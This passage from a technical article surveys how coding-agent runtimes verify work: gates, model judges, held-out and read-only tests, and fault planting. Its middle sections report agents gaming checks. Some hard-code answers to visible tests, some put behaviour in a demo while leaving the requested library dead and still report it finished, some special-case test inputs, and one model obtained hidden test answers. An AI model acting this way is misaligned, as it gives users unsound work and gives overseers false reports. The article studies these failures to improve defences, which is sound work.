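The audits multiplied the total number of steps by 4.6 without improving the result. The difference of five tasks could easily be chance, so there is no good evidence that the audits did harm either. Between 78% and 85% of the audits led to no code changes, and when the agent did continue, it nearly always returned to the same part of the program. The completion messages in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* did somewhat better on average, but they were tested with stronger models and partly different tasks, so the two results don't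 contradict each other.

The last two rows show what changed when the runtime collected its own evidence. The agent writes a reproduction, a script that triggers the reported bug, and the runtime runs it with and without the patch. The patch gets full credit only if the script fails without it and passes with it. If the script passes both times, the patch gets no credit and the search abandons that part of the program.

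For `is_leap_year`, a script that tests only 2020 passes on both the old and new versions, so it gets no credit. A script that tests 1900 fails on the old version and passes on the new one. But it would produce the same result with the fix that is wrong for 2000, so even a good result shows only that the patch changed the behaviour under test.

The whole procedure tries up to eight combinations of location and repair method, so its lead over a single attempt is not due to the check alone. A comparison that removes one part of the check, the run on the old code, is better evidence of the check's effect. Without that run, the procedure solved 27 fewer tasks. Allowing the search to stop after a strong result also saved work. When Mohsin and colleagues made it continue, it still solved 264 tasks but needed 728 steps per task instead of 503.

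The verdict depends on a script that the model wrote, and such scripts are often wrong. On a fixed set of patches whose correct verdicts were known, the untrained model's tests accepted 30% of the wrong patches and rejected 32% of the correct ones. After the researchers trained the model to write tests that detect faulty variants of a patch, its tests accepted 12.6% of the wrong patches and still rejected 20% of the correct ones, which a gate built on these tests would send back.

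### Verdicts that bind the agent

In an audit, the model has the last word. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, propose a stricter definition of verification with four conditions:

- The verdict comes from a different component than the one that produced the work.
- The controlling program enforces the verdict, so the agent can't treat it as advice.
- Each verifier checks one level of the task, such as a single step, the way the parts fit together or the final result. A rejection then shows where the fault arose.
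- The number of rejections is finite. When it runs out, the system declines to deliver a result and names the level that failed.

Spotify's verifiers meet the first two conditions, and the audit hook meets neither. The critics in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* are separate from the agent, but their verdict binds it for only one round, so they can delay the end of a run but not prevent it.

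Afoud and Wu tried part of their design in a pilot on question answering, not code. An agent with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to answer five questions, each requiring four linked facts from a set of paragraphs. Seven deterministic gates checked each answer, for example that it wasn't empty and that it named a person if the question began with "who".

Without the gates, the agent answered none of the questions. It used all 12 of its allowed steps every time, and when the researchers removed the limit, it called the same tool until the model provider refused further requests. With the gates, it answered eight of ten questions correctly and declined to answer the other two. The ten were five questions asked twice with identical results, so the result amounts to four of five.

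The version with gates also had loop controls, one of which stops the agent from executing the same action twice. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this control could have prevented the failure without the gates, and they plan to test the gates and the loop controls separately.

Across the whole pilot, the gates rejected something 24 times, and in 8 of those cases the retry produced a different result that passed. Model judges rejected something three times, which led to one correction. The researchers say the gates add no cost because no gate calls a model. But the retries do call a model, and in a software project the gates would include builds and test runs that take minutes.

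### Checking only some steps

A strict check after every step would take a lot of computation. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small 4-billion-parameter model to decide where closer checking is worthwhile. The small model scores each action before the agent carries it out. If the score is high, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the coding model proposes alternatives and the small model picks the best one.

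SWE-VERIFIER acts at the execution boundary and cannot keep a turn open, but an earlier experiment in the same paper tested when to compare alternatives. With MiniMax-M2.7 as the coding model, comparing them at every step gave a 76.0% solve rate at 2.32 times the cost of the plain agent. Comparing them only at the closing steps, about 4% of the total, gave 76.6% at 1.29 times the cost. Checks at regular intervals didn't bring the same benefit. The end of a run therefore seems to be a good place to use a limited verification budget.

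The table shows the main results with the same coding model on SWE-bench Verified.

| Verification | Tasks solved | Steps checked | Cost |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 75.5% | 0% | 1.00× |
| Every step, by the coding model itself | 75.3% | 100% | 3.35× |
| Every step, by an untrained small model | 76.4% | 100% | 2.26× |
| Best of three complete runs, chosen by the coding model | 75.9% | – | 3.50× |
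| Selected steps, by an untrained small model | 76.9% | 12.6% | 1.20× |
| Selected steps, by the trained small model | 77.2% | 3.4% | 1.09× |

Selective checking cost 52% less in total than checking every step with the small model, and 67% less than checking every step with the coding model. It still cost 9% more than no verification. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the coding model, the share of solved tasks rose from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost.

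These savings are clearer than the gains in accuracy. Both gains are about 1.7 points, while the reported spread for a single configuration is around one point either way. Zou and colleagues count the small model's computing time as free because it runs locally, and they tuned the threshold for MiniMax on a subset of the same benchmark. The untrained small model came within 0.3 points of the trained one, so most of the benefit may come from being selective.

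### Gates and judges compared

| | Deterministic gate | Model judge |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Repeatability | The same code gets the same verdict, unless a test fails at random | The same code can get a different verdict on another run or after a model update |
| Coverage | Faults for which someone has written a test or a rule | Also unrequested changes, missed requirements and other questions of interpretation |
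| Cost of one check | Computing time, from milliseconds to minutes | At least one model call, and many if the judge runs its own tests |

Repeatability matters most when the agent can try again. If an agent resubmits the same faulty code to a deterministic gate, it fails again. A judge may let it through on a later attempt. Suppose a judge accepts a certain faulty change with probability *q* each time, independently of earlier reviews. After *k* attempts, the probability that the change has got through is

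1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If a judge wrongly accepts a faulty change with probability *q* = 0.1 and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least once in five attempts is 41%. The real figure would usually be lower, because a judge's errors on the same change are partly systematic. But a judge that seems reliable in a single review can still let faulty work through if the runtime allows unlimited retries.

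Adding judges causes the opposite problem, in which the agent has to revise correct work. In one experiment in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, up to four judges reviewed the same work, and a single objection was enough to send it back. If each judge wrongly objects to 10% of correct work, and their errors are independent, four judges together send back 34% of it.

A judge is worth using despite these drawbacks because it can check things that tests cannot. Spotify used one to check whether a change stayed within its instructions, which its tests could not do. A judge may still be wrong, especially if it is the same model as the agent. Afoud and Wu used one model for both roles in their pilot, and they argue that such a judge shares the agent's blind spots. They suggest using a stronger model as the judge, or asking the judge questions that it can answer from evidence collected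 by ordinary software.

Running the gates first saves money, since the judge then reads only work that builds and passes its tests. Some of the problems a judge finds can also be turned into gates. In the pilot, the agent once submitted a placeholder as its answer. The placeholder passed all seven gates, but the judge rejected it. A new gate to catch this case took three lines of code. Osmani similarly recommends turning a recurring test failure into a hook or a written rule.

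### When the check never passes

A check that can prevent an agent from ending its turn can keep the turn open forever, because the agent may be unable to fix the fault or the check may require something impossible. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, a judge reviewed the agent's plan before the search began. It rejected all five plans because they didn't guarantee that two things would turn out to be the same. No plan can guarantee what a search will find, so no revision could have satisfied the judge. The same problem occurs when a software test needs a network connection and the agent is working in a sandbox without one.

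Runtimes usually limit the number of rejections, the running time or the cost. They can also stop when the same check has failed several times for the same reason, which ends a hopeless run sooner. The systems above differ in what they do when one of these conditions is met.

| System | Limit | What happens at the limit |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Spotify | Not published | The pull request doesn't open and the user gets an error |
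| Completion messages in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* | One message | The runtime accepts the work |
| Critics in the same study | One objection, or up to four rounds in a separate test | The runtime accepts the work |
| Audit hook of Mohsin and colleagues | Three audits | The agent's current patch stands |
| Proposal by Afoud and Wu | A fixed number of rejections per level | The system declines and names the level that failed |

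The separate test with several rounds gives some idea of how many rounds to allow. With one round of criticism, the agents succeeded in 62.7% of attempts on Terminal-Bench at an average cost of $0.47. A second round raised this to 65.6% at $0.61, and allowing up to four rounds raised it to 66.1% at $0.77. Most of the gain from extra rounds therefore came from the second, though its effect varied by model. Qwen3.7-Max rose from 59.5% to 70.2%, while Kimi fell from 60.7% to 58.3%. Further rounds also give an agent more chances to pass the check without doing the task.

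Whether to accept or withhold the work at the limit depends on who receives it. On a benchmark, accepting it doesn't lower the score, because a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. In a company, a faulty pull request wastes a reviewer's time and may reach production, so Spotify's policy makes sense for unattended agents. When a developer is waiting, the runtime can hand over the unfinished work, as long as it records the check as failed.

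A useful record also shows where the work got stuck. In a code example from Afoud and Wu, the same gate rejects an edit three times. The run stops with a note that the second edit's patch does not apply, and the system keeps the edits that already passed.

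## When the agent works toward the check

A gate is useful only if passing it usually means that the agent did what the user asked. But an agent can also pass by fitting its work to the check. Suppose the tests for `is_leap_year` cover 2019, 2020, 2023, 2024 and 1900, and the agent writes

`return year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900`

All five tests pass, yet the function is wrong for 1800 and 2100. This kind of failure is a more serious objection to runtime checks than their overhead or false alarms, because enforcing the checks doesn't prevent it. Here the agent ran the tests, and the gate opened as designed when they passed.

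### A library that the tests never reached

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave two commercial agents the large job of rebuilding a Microsoft table component for web pages as a reusable library for the Angular framework. The original component, written for a different framework, React, lets users select rows, sort, resize columns and move between cells with the keyboard. Its code served as the specification, which left little doubt about the intended behaviour. Both agents were GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5.

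The researchers had 222 tests that operate the table in a browser. A browser can't display a library on its own, so the tests ran on a demo application that was supposed to use the library. The agents could run the tests but not read their source code. They saw only each test's name and result, such as a pass for "sort arrow moves to clicked column".

The task description was the same in every run and asked for reusable building blocks, not a single large demo. The other instructions differed between three conditions:

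- **No tests.** The agent checked its work however it liked, and the researchers ran the 222 tests afterwards.
- **Tests with a warning.** The agent could run the tests at any time, but its instructions described them as a development aid and not the goal.
- **Tests without the warning.** The instructions omitted that sentence and some technical guidance. They told the agent to finish when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

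Each agent made three runs per condition, for a total of 18.

The test score measures how the demo behaves, but not whether the library produces that behavior. Ma and colleagues therefore audited the code for selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. They counted a part as dead if the library contained it but the demo used its own copy, and as missing if the library had no working version.

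| Condition | Model | Tests passed in each run, of 222 | Dead or missing parts, of 4 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| No tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| No tests | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests with a warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests with a warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Tests without the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
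| Tests without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real libraries that failed between 33 and 74 of the tests. They had written their own unit tests, but these did not operate the table as a user would. One agent considered a browser test and decided that its unit tests were enough.

With the tests available, eleven of the twelve runs scored 221 or 222. In seven of those, at least one part of the library was dead or missing. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library folder, but reported a finished implementation in its closing message. The twelfth run scored 161. Its agent looked at the test tool's help text but never ran the tests, and finished a real but incomplete library in about nine minutes.

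A gate that required 221 passes would therefore have accepted eleven runs, seven of which had a defective library. It would have rejected the remaining seven runs, all of which delivered a library that someone could have completed.

An audit that only reads code can misjudge it, so Ma and colleagues confirmed the verdicts with an ablation. They replaced the library's own method for a part with one that does nothing, then reran the tests for that part. If the demo depends on the library, some tests should then fail. They compared two runs that had both passed all 29 resizing tests. After the replacement, all 29 still passed in the GPT-5.5 run, so the library's resizing code had contributed nothing, while 12 failed in the Claude run. Replacing the method changed no results for any of the twelve dead parts, and it broke all three working parts they tried as controls.

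### What 18 runs on one task can support

The ablation is strong evidence that the failure occurred in these runs, but the experiment provides little evidence of how often it occurs elsewhere. The failure affected seven of the twelve runs with access to the tests, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 85%. That interval applies only to the two agents and one component in the experiment.

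In the table, the failure appeared in five of six GPT-5.5 runs and two of six Claude runs. When the same runs are grouped by warning, it appeared in two of six with the warning and five of six without it. Either difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.24 for each). The two sets of instructions also differ in ways other than the warning, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

The zeros for the runs without tests are not a clean baseline, because they partly follow from the study's design. The agents in those runs had built no demo that the tests could use, so the researchers wrote one for each library and made it call the library. The audit could not have found a dead part there, because the agents did not choose what the demo used. One Claude library lacked a component for arrow-key navigation, but the researchers' demo supplied the markup that the tests needed, and the audit recorded no problem.

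Ma and colleagues call the tests honest because a correct rebuild passes all 222. But the tests examined only the demo, which the agent wrote, while the user wanted the library. The result may therefore reflect the placement of the check as much as the agents' behavior. Still, the instructions were clear about what to deliver, and the agents' notes suggest that some of the narrowing was deliberate. One GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

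Claude runs with access to the tests also left out work that no test covered, even when the library worked. All three Claude runs without access to the tests included a package manifest, which other projects need in order to install the library, and 10 or 11 files of unit tests. None of the six runs with access included a manifest or unit tests, though four of them produced a fully working library.

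### Visible tests against held-out tests

Another way to detect this problem is to withhold some tests from the agent. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this for 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent receives a specification and visible tests that mostly check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine those features. In the database task, for example, one visible test joins two tables and another groups rows, while a held-out test does both in a single query.

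The measure is the gap between the two scores:

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Suppose the held-out tests for `is_leap_year` cover 1700, 1800, 2000 and 2100. The version that makes an exception for 1900 passes all the visible tests but only one of these four, so its gap is 75 points. The earlier faulty fix, which treats no century year as a leap year, also passes all the visible tests but fails for 2000, so its gap is 25 points. This second gap comes from an ordinary mistake, not from gaming the tests.

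Across roughly 2,000 runs, most agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests, while their held-out scores varied widely. Zhao and colleagues found several patterns:

- The gap grew with the size of the program. At the 90th percentile, it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, or about 8 points per doubling. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Size is a poor predictor for any particular run, though (R² = 0.21).
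- Stronger models had smaller gaps on average, but even the strongest had some.
- The software that decided which version of a program to develop further also affected the gap, but no method removed it. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had an average gap of 43 to 48 points under all three methods.
- Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often grew worse.

In the most extreme case, Codex was asked to write a C compiler and produced a 2,900-line program that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search had already found a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the controlling software selected the program with stored answers because it had the higher visible score. A runtime that keeps whichever version passes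 the most tests can therefore discard a real solution that the model has already produced.

Zhao and colleagues report that such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a join.

SpecBench calls the whole gap between visible and held-out test scores "reward hacking", a term for scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. Its own case study shows that this is too broad. The study tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, in a project that never used SpecBench's tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points, even though Claude had not worked toward the visible tests. Most of the compiler's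 failures were on invalid programs that it should have rejected. The held-out set includes 61 tests of this kind, while the visible tests check features of valid programs.

The median gap for one group of agents on the same task was 55 points, so the difference between the two sets of tests can't explain the whole gap. But the supervised compiler is much larger, at 186,000 lines, and half of the held-out tests come from the public test suite that its developers had used. The remaining 40 points therefore reflect both fitting to the tests and the difficulty of writing a compiler. For someone deciding whether to accept the code, the cause may not matter, since the visible tests overstated the code's quality.

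### When cheating counts as success

How evaluators count runs in which the agent cheats can greatly change a measurement. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same runtime. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

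| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement of the model's abilities. The highest is far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably. The middle interval is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Even the standard method can overestimate the model's abilities by counting undetected cheating as success, or underestimate them by counting a task as failed when the model might have solved it honestly.

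Based on other benchmark results, METR believed the model was not far ahead of its competitors, so the highest figure probably doesn't reflect its ability. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to review METR's post, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

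These tasks test the model, not anyone's gate. But a runtime that only counts passes implements the choice in the last row of the table, usually without anyone having decided on it.

### Keeping tests back

Held-out tests would have exposed the table of stored answers at once, but they would not have helped with the Angular library. The source code of the 222 tests there was already hidden, and more browser tests of the same demo would presumably have passed too.

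Hiding every test can also seriously hurt an agent's performance on ordinary tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters existing programming tasks so that their tests contradict the written specification. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, so every pass counts as cheating. On one version of the benchmark, GPT-5 passed 54% of these impossible tasks. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero for the models tested, but those models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

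In the Angular experiment, the seven runs that did not use the tests scored between 148 and 189, while the other eleven scored 221 or 222. Some of that difference may come from extra effort, since Claude worked for 17 to 27 minutes without the tests and for 65 to 221 minutes with them. But the best results, three perfect scores with a working library each time, came from Claude when it had the tests and a warning about their purpose. Hiding all the tests would have given up those results.

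Alternatively, the runtime can show the agent some tests and save the rest for the end of the turn. If the saved tests fail and the runtime returns the details, the agent can fix the fault, but those tests are no longer held out, so passing them later is weaker evidence that the code is correct. If the runtime returns only "failed", the tests stay held out, but the agent has little information for fixing the fault. Ma and colleagues suggest trying intermediate forms, such as reporting only the number of failures or limiting how often the agent can run the tests, but have not tested any. The runtime could also give the held-out result to a human reviewer, who can use it without revealing anything to the agent.

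Zhao and colleagues tried the opposite approach and showed the agents more tests, including combinations of features. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler it rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about 9 points, so the improvement there amounts to only about three tests.

Held-out tests also have to be inaccessible to the agent. In some of METR's runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about a hidden test suite or the expected answer. A runtime can reduce this risk by running the held-out tests on a copy of the finished work, in an environment the agent never enters.

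### Protecting the check from changes

An agent can still read and run read-only test files, so it loses no feedback. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, making the tests read-only restored performance on ordinary tasks and was particularly effective with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. It did not stop agents from writing code that treated the test's input as a special case.

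More recent models seem to take that second route more often than the first. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude models impossible tasks of the same kind and allowed them to edit the tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. Every pass came from a special case in the program, and no agent left an edited test behind, so making the test files read-only would have prevented none of them. The figures come from one researcher at a small company and from short programming puzzles, so they may not carry over to larger projects.

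A stronger form of protection gives the agent one check to work with and keeps a second out of its reach. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), each task has a scorer that the agent can read and sometimes edit, and a separate evaluator that runs in an isolated container and recomputes the result on data the agent can't access. The agent still gets feedback from the scorer, but the final verdict doesn't depend on files the agent controls. However, someone has to build and maintain both checks.

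The instructions given with a check also affect how often an agent cheats. Ghosh repeated 60 of the impossible tasks with one sentence added to Sonnet's prompt. Without the sentence, Sonnet cheated on 22. A notice that someone would review the work, or that the session was recorded, reduced this to 6, and an instruction not to write special cases for tests reduced it to 1. Performance on ordinary tasks did not change measurably. The warning in the Angular experiment was less effective, since two of the three GPT-5.5 runs with it still bypassed the library. Its wording, "not the goal", left the agent to infer which behaviour to avoid, while the ban on special cases named it.

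A runtime can also ask the agent for a final report. When Ghosh did this, the agents disclosed the special case in all 55 of the cheating runs studied. Without being asked, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of 52 cheating runs. The request takes one more model call, but a runtime can't rely on the report alone, because several agents in the Angular experiment described a complete library that they had not delivered.

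Agents sometimes cheat because they have no honest way to finish. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, and it slightly reduced performance on ordinary tasks. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the cheating rate on impossible tasks from 33% to 38%, averaged over all the models, but it also raised the success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%. Multiple submissions therefore make sense if the project's tests are nearly always right, but not if they often contradict the request.

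### Checking a second property

The audit of the Angular library ran after the agents had finished, so it took no feedback away from them. It also found a failure that neither hidden nor protected tests would have found. Its main drawback is that someone has to think of the second property in advance. The requirement that the demo use the library is obvious only once the failure has occurred, and the same audit would be useless for a database or a compiler. A model judge needs less preparation but has the weaknesses described earlier.

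Even for this narrow audit, the researchers had to tell their script where to look in some runs because each agent had arranged its files differently. The script also counts any reference to the library as use, so it can miss a part that the demo mentions but doesn't depend on.

For a library, a more direct solution is for the person who sets the task to write the demo, an application that uses the library through a fixed interface, and run the tests on that. The agent can still see the results, but it can no longer pass by putting the behaviour in the demo. Ma and colleagues did something similar when they scored the runs without tests, but it took a lot of code. The six demos ranged from 1,240 to 3,392 lines, partly because every agent had chosen its own interface. An early version of one demo also supplied navigation that the library lacked, and correcting this lowered the run's score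 from 170 to 148.

The ablation needs less preparation than a new demo. The runtime disables a part of the library that is supposed to matter and reruns the existing tests, which takes one extra test run per part. In effect, this seeds a fault in the library to check whether the tests detect it. If no test fails, either the delivered program doesn't use that part or the tests don't cover it, and either is useful to know before accepting the work. Ma and colleagues used the ablation only after the agents had finished, so their experiment did not test whether agents that saw the result during the work would start working toward that check as well.

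## Whether a generated test can fail

Ma and colleagues' ablation on the Angular library checked the tests as well as the code. The same method can check a single test written by an agent. Many such tests need this check because they run the code without verifying the result.

### How much agent-written tests check

Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined the tests in 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened in 2,807 public repositories. They merged each pull request's changes to a test file into one patch, which gave 86,156 patches, and searched the added lines for assertions, which are statements that make a test fail if a condition does not hold.

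They called a patch strong if it compared a value with an expected one, or checked for an error, a type or the presence of an item. They called a patch weak if it contained no assertion, or only checked that something existed, that a condition was true, that one function called another, or that the output matched a stored copy. By this standard, 80.2% of the patches were weak.

That figure probably overstates the problem. If an agent renames a variable in an existing test file, the added lines may contain no assertion even though the file has dozens. Newly created files are a fairer sample, and the share rated strong among them ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The method also judges an assertion's form, not its content. It rates `assert is_leap_year(2000)` as weak because the line compares no values, even though it fully checks the result for that year. `assert is_leap_year(1900)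 == True` counts as strong, but 1900 was not a leap year. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so current agents may perform differently.

After adjusting for the size of the change, project popularity, agent, language and type of task, Banik and colleagues found that pull requests combining several kinds of strong assertion had 28% higher odds of being merged than those with weak tests. Without the adjustment, the strong group had the lower merge rate, 59.7% against 72.6%, but its pull requests were much larger changes to more popular projects.

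*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents use the tests they write while working. Six models each attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with a minimal runtime that left testing mostly to the model. Five of them regularly wrote test files, which contained 44,196 statements that print a value and 8,796 assertions. The model may notice a mistake when it reads a printed value. However, a script that only prints will finish normally whatever the value is, so a runtime that relies on the script's exit code would record a pass every time.

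Models that wrote more tests did not solve more tasks. GPT-5.2 created a test file in 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8% of the tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking created one in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Because the models also differ in strength, Chen and colleagues reran four of them with a changed prompt to separate that from the effect of testing.

| Model | Added instruction | Tasks solved, original prompt | Tasks solved, new prompt | Change in input tokens |
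| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.2 | Write a new test file | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a new test file | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new test files | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new test files | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in solved tasks is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction on nearly every task, gained 27 tasks and lost 27 others. The two models that had to stop writing test files solved 22 fewer tasks between them (p ≈ 0.14). Kimi's 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2, so a real loss of several points is possible. Each prompt had only one run per task, and some of the original runs used an older version of the runtime. Agents told not to write test files could still run the project's own tests or short checks in the shell.

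The experiment suggests that test files did little to help these agents work, at least on bug fixes in projects with existing tests. It doesn't show how useful the files would be as a gate, which depends on whether they fail when the code is wrong.

### Planting a fault

A tutorial on freeCodeCamp presents spec-verify, an add-on for Claude Code that puts each generated test through a falsifiability test. The general procedure has four steps:

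1. Run the check on the version of the code that people currently accept as correct. It has to pass. If it fails, the check or the code is wrong, and someone has to find out which before going on.
2. Plant one fault of the kind that the check is supposed to find.
3. Run the check again with nothing else changed.
4. Record the result and restore the code.

The result is "detected" if the check fails after a fault is planted, and "vacuous" if it still passes. It is "not testable" if nobody can plant a suitable fault or if the behaviour varies too much between runs for one result to be reliable. A failure should also have the right cause. If the planted fault stops the program from starting, almost any test will fail, including one that checks nothing.

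In the tutorial's example, a function removes duplicate session files. Two files with the same contents are duplicates even if their names differ. One generated test asserts only that the function's result is not `None`. A better test creates two files with the same contents and different names, and asserts that the function returns only the first. The planted fault makes the function compare file names instead of contents. The better test then fails, but the first test still passes, so it is vacuous.

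The tool takes this fault from a companion tool's list of assumptions the agent made when it interpreted the request. One was that a file's name identifies the session. The user corrected that assumption, and the planted fault reintroduces it. This limits the extra work to one run per requirement, but it covers only mistakes that somebody thought of.

Planting a fault would also have exposed the flaw in the palindrome test from the Zstd experiment, because the test would still have passed without the step that reverses the bits.

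This method can't test some requirements. For example, the tutorial's author added a sentence to a prompt to stop a chatbot from inventing documentation, and there was no function whose output a test could check. spec-verify lets a person sign off on such a requirement in writing, whereas a vacuous test always blocks completion. The author signed off after all five runs were clean, but in a harder retest only 66.7% of answers were clean. At that rate, five runs in a row would still be clean about 13% of the time, so the first five runs were weak evidence. The author reports no measurements of how often the tool finds vacuous tests in practice or whether it improves code.

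### Detection rate

A single planted fault gives an answer about that fault only. To describe a whole test suite, testers plant many faults, one at a time, and count:

detection rate = faults that the suite detects / planted faults that change the program's behaviour

For faults in code, this is the mutation score.

Suppose the accepted version of `is_leap_year` is

`return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`

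The table shows six changes to it and two test suites. The original suite tests the years 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024, and the larger one adds 1900 and 2000.

| Change to the code | Four years | Six years |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Always return false | Detected | Detected |
| Drop the rule for century years | Missed | Detected, by 1900 |
| Drop the exception for years divisible by 400 | Missed | Detected, by 2000 |
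| Replace `year % 4` with `year % 2` | Missed | Missed |
| Replace `year % 400` with `year % 200` | Missed | Missed |
| Replace `year % 400` with `year % 16` | Missed | Missed |

The last change doesn't affect the program's answers, because a century year is divisible by 400 exactly when it is divisible by 16, and the program ignores that part of the line for other years. Excluding that change leaves five faults, of which the four-year suite detects one and the six-year suite detects three. The six-year suite misses the other two because it has no even year that isn't divisible by four, such as 2022, and no year divisible by 200 but not by 400, such as 1800. With those two years added, it detects all five.

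A test suite's detection rate depends on which faults are planted. Almost any test detects a function that always returns false, so including many crude faults inflates the rate. In *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of document editing, the checks detected 174 of 180 planted errors. But 72 of the 180 were deleted or unreadable files, and the checks detected all of them. On the other 108 errors, such as wrong content or damage to parts that should have stayed the same, the rate was still 94%.

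### Equivalent faults and the cost of reruns

Testers call a change like `year % 16` an equivalent mutant because it alters the code but not its behaviour, so no test of that behaviour can detect it. Counting it makes the suite seem worse than it is. An agent told to detect every planted fault may waste hours trying to write a test that catches it or, worse, may write one that inspects the text of the source code.

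No program can recognise every equivalent mutant, so people or models have to review some of the faults that the tests miss. *Mutation testing for the agentic era*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives another example of an equivalent mutant. If `x` is an unsigned number, which cannot be negative, then `x > 0` and `x != 0` mean the same thing. A tool that uses the syntax of the language but not the type of `x` will still replace one with the other.

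Running time is a bigger obstacle. In Trail of Bits' example, a five-minute test suite and 1,000 planted faults take 83 hours. The firm suggests several ways to reduce this:

- Plant faults only in the most important parts of the program.
- Run a few fast tests first, and run the full suite only on faults that those tests miss.
- For each part of the program, run only the tests that belong to it.
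- If no test notices that a whole line is missing, skip the subtler changes to that line.

The post introduces the firm's own tools and doesn't report how much time these methods save. Sampling also saves time if the aim is to estimate the rate rather than find every gap. Testing a random sample of 100 of the 1,000 faults takes about eight hours and estimates the rate to within about 10 percentage points. After a small edit, a runtime could plant a few faults in the changed lines, which would add only a few minutes.

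### A suite that passes the usual validation

People often validate a set of checks by running it once on a good version of a program and once on a badly broken one. Xu and Tao (2026) show in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* that this can reveal little about the checks. Their program rebuilds a chat conversation on a user's screen from messages that may arrive late, twice or in the wrong order. They wrote eleven checks, a correct version and a version with six defects. The correct version passed every check, and the broken one failed eight.

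They then removed only the part of the correct version that recognises repeated messages. All eleven checks still passed, including two whose stated purpose was to test for repeats. The program had a second safeguard that rejects any message with an old sequence number, and the repeated messages in the tests all had one, so the tests had been exercising that safeguard instead.

Xu and Tao added a check for this case and then froze the suite. A reader who knew the titles of the checks but not their inputs specified ten more faults, and the suite detected five. With only ten faults, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 19% to 81%. The reader was also trying to get past the suite, so the rate for ordinary mistakes may be higher.

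Comparing the faulty and correct programs step by step showed why the tests missed five faults. Three of them made no difference when the program ran on the test inputs. One of these made the program ignore capitalization when it compared session names, and every name in the tests differed in more than capitalization. A stricter assertion can't detect such a fault, just as no assertion about the year 2020 can detect `year % 2`. The other two faults changed the program's internal records but nothing that a check could read. For these, a tester can either add an input that makes the difference visible to a check or let the checks read more of the internal state.

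The researchers added five new inputs and reused the existing assertions, and the suite then detected all ten faults. They call this a repair because they chose the inputs after studying the faults the suite had missed. The suite might do much worse on ten new faults. All the software in the experiment is artificial, which makes the causes clear, but the experiment doesn't show how often real suites have such gaps.

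### What a pass is worth

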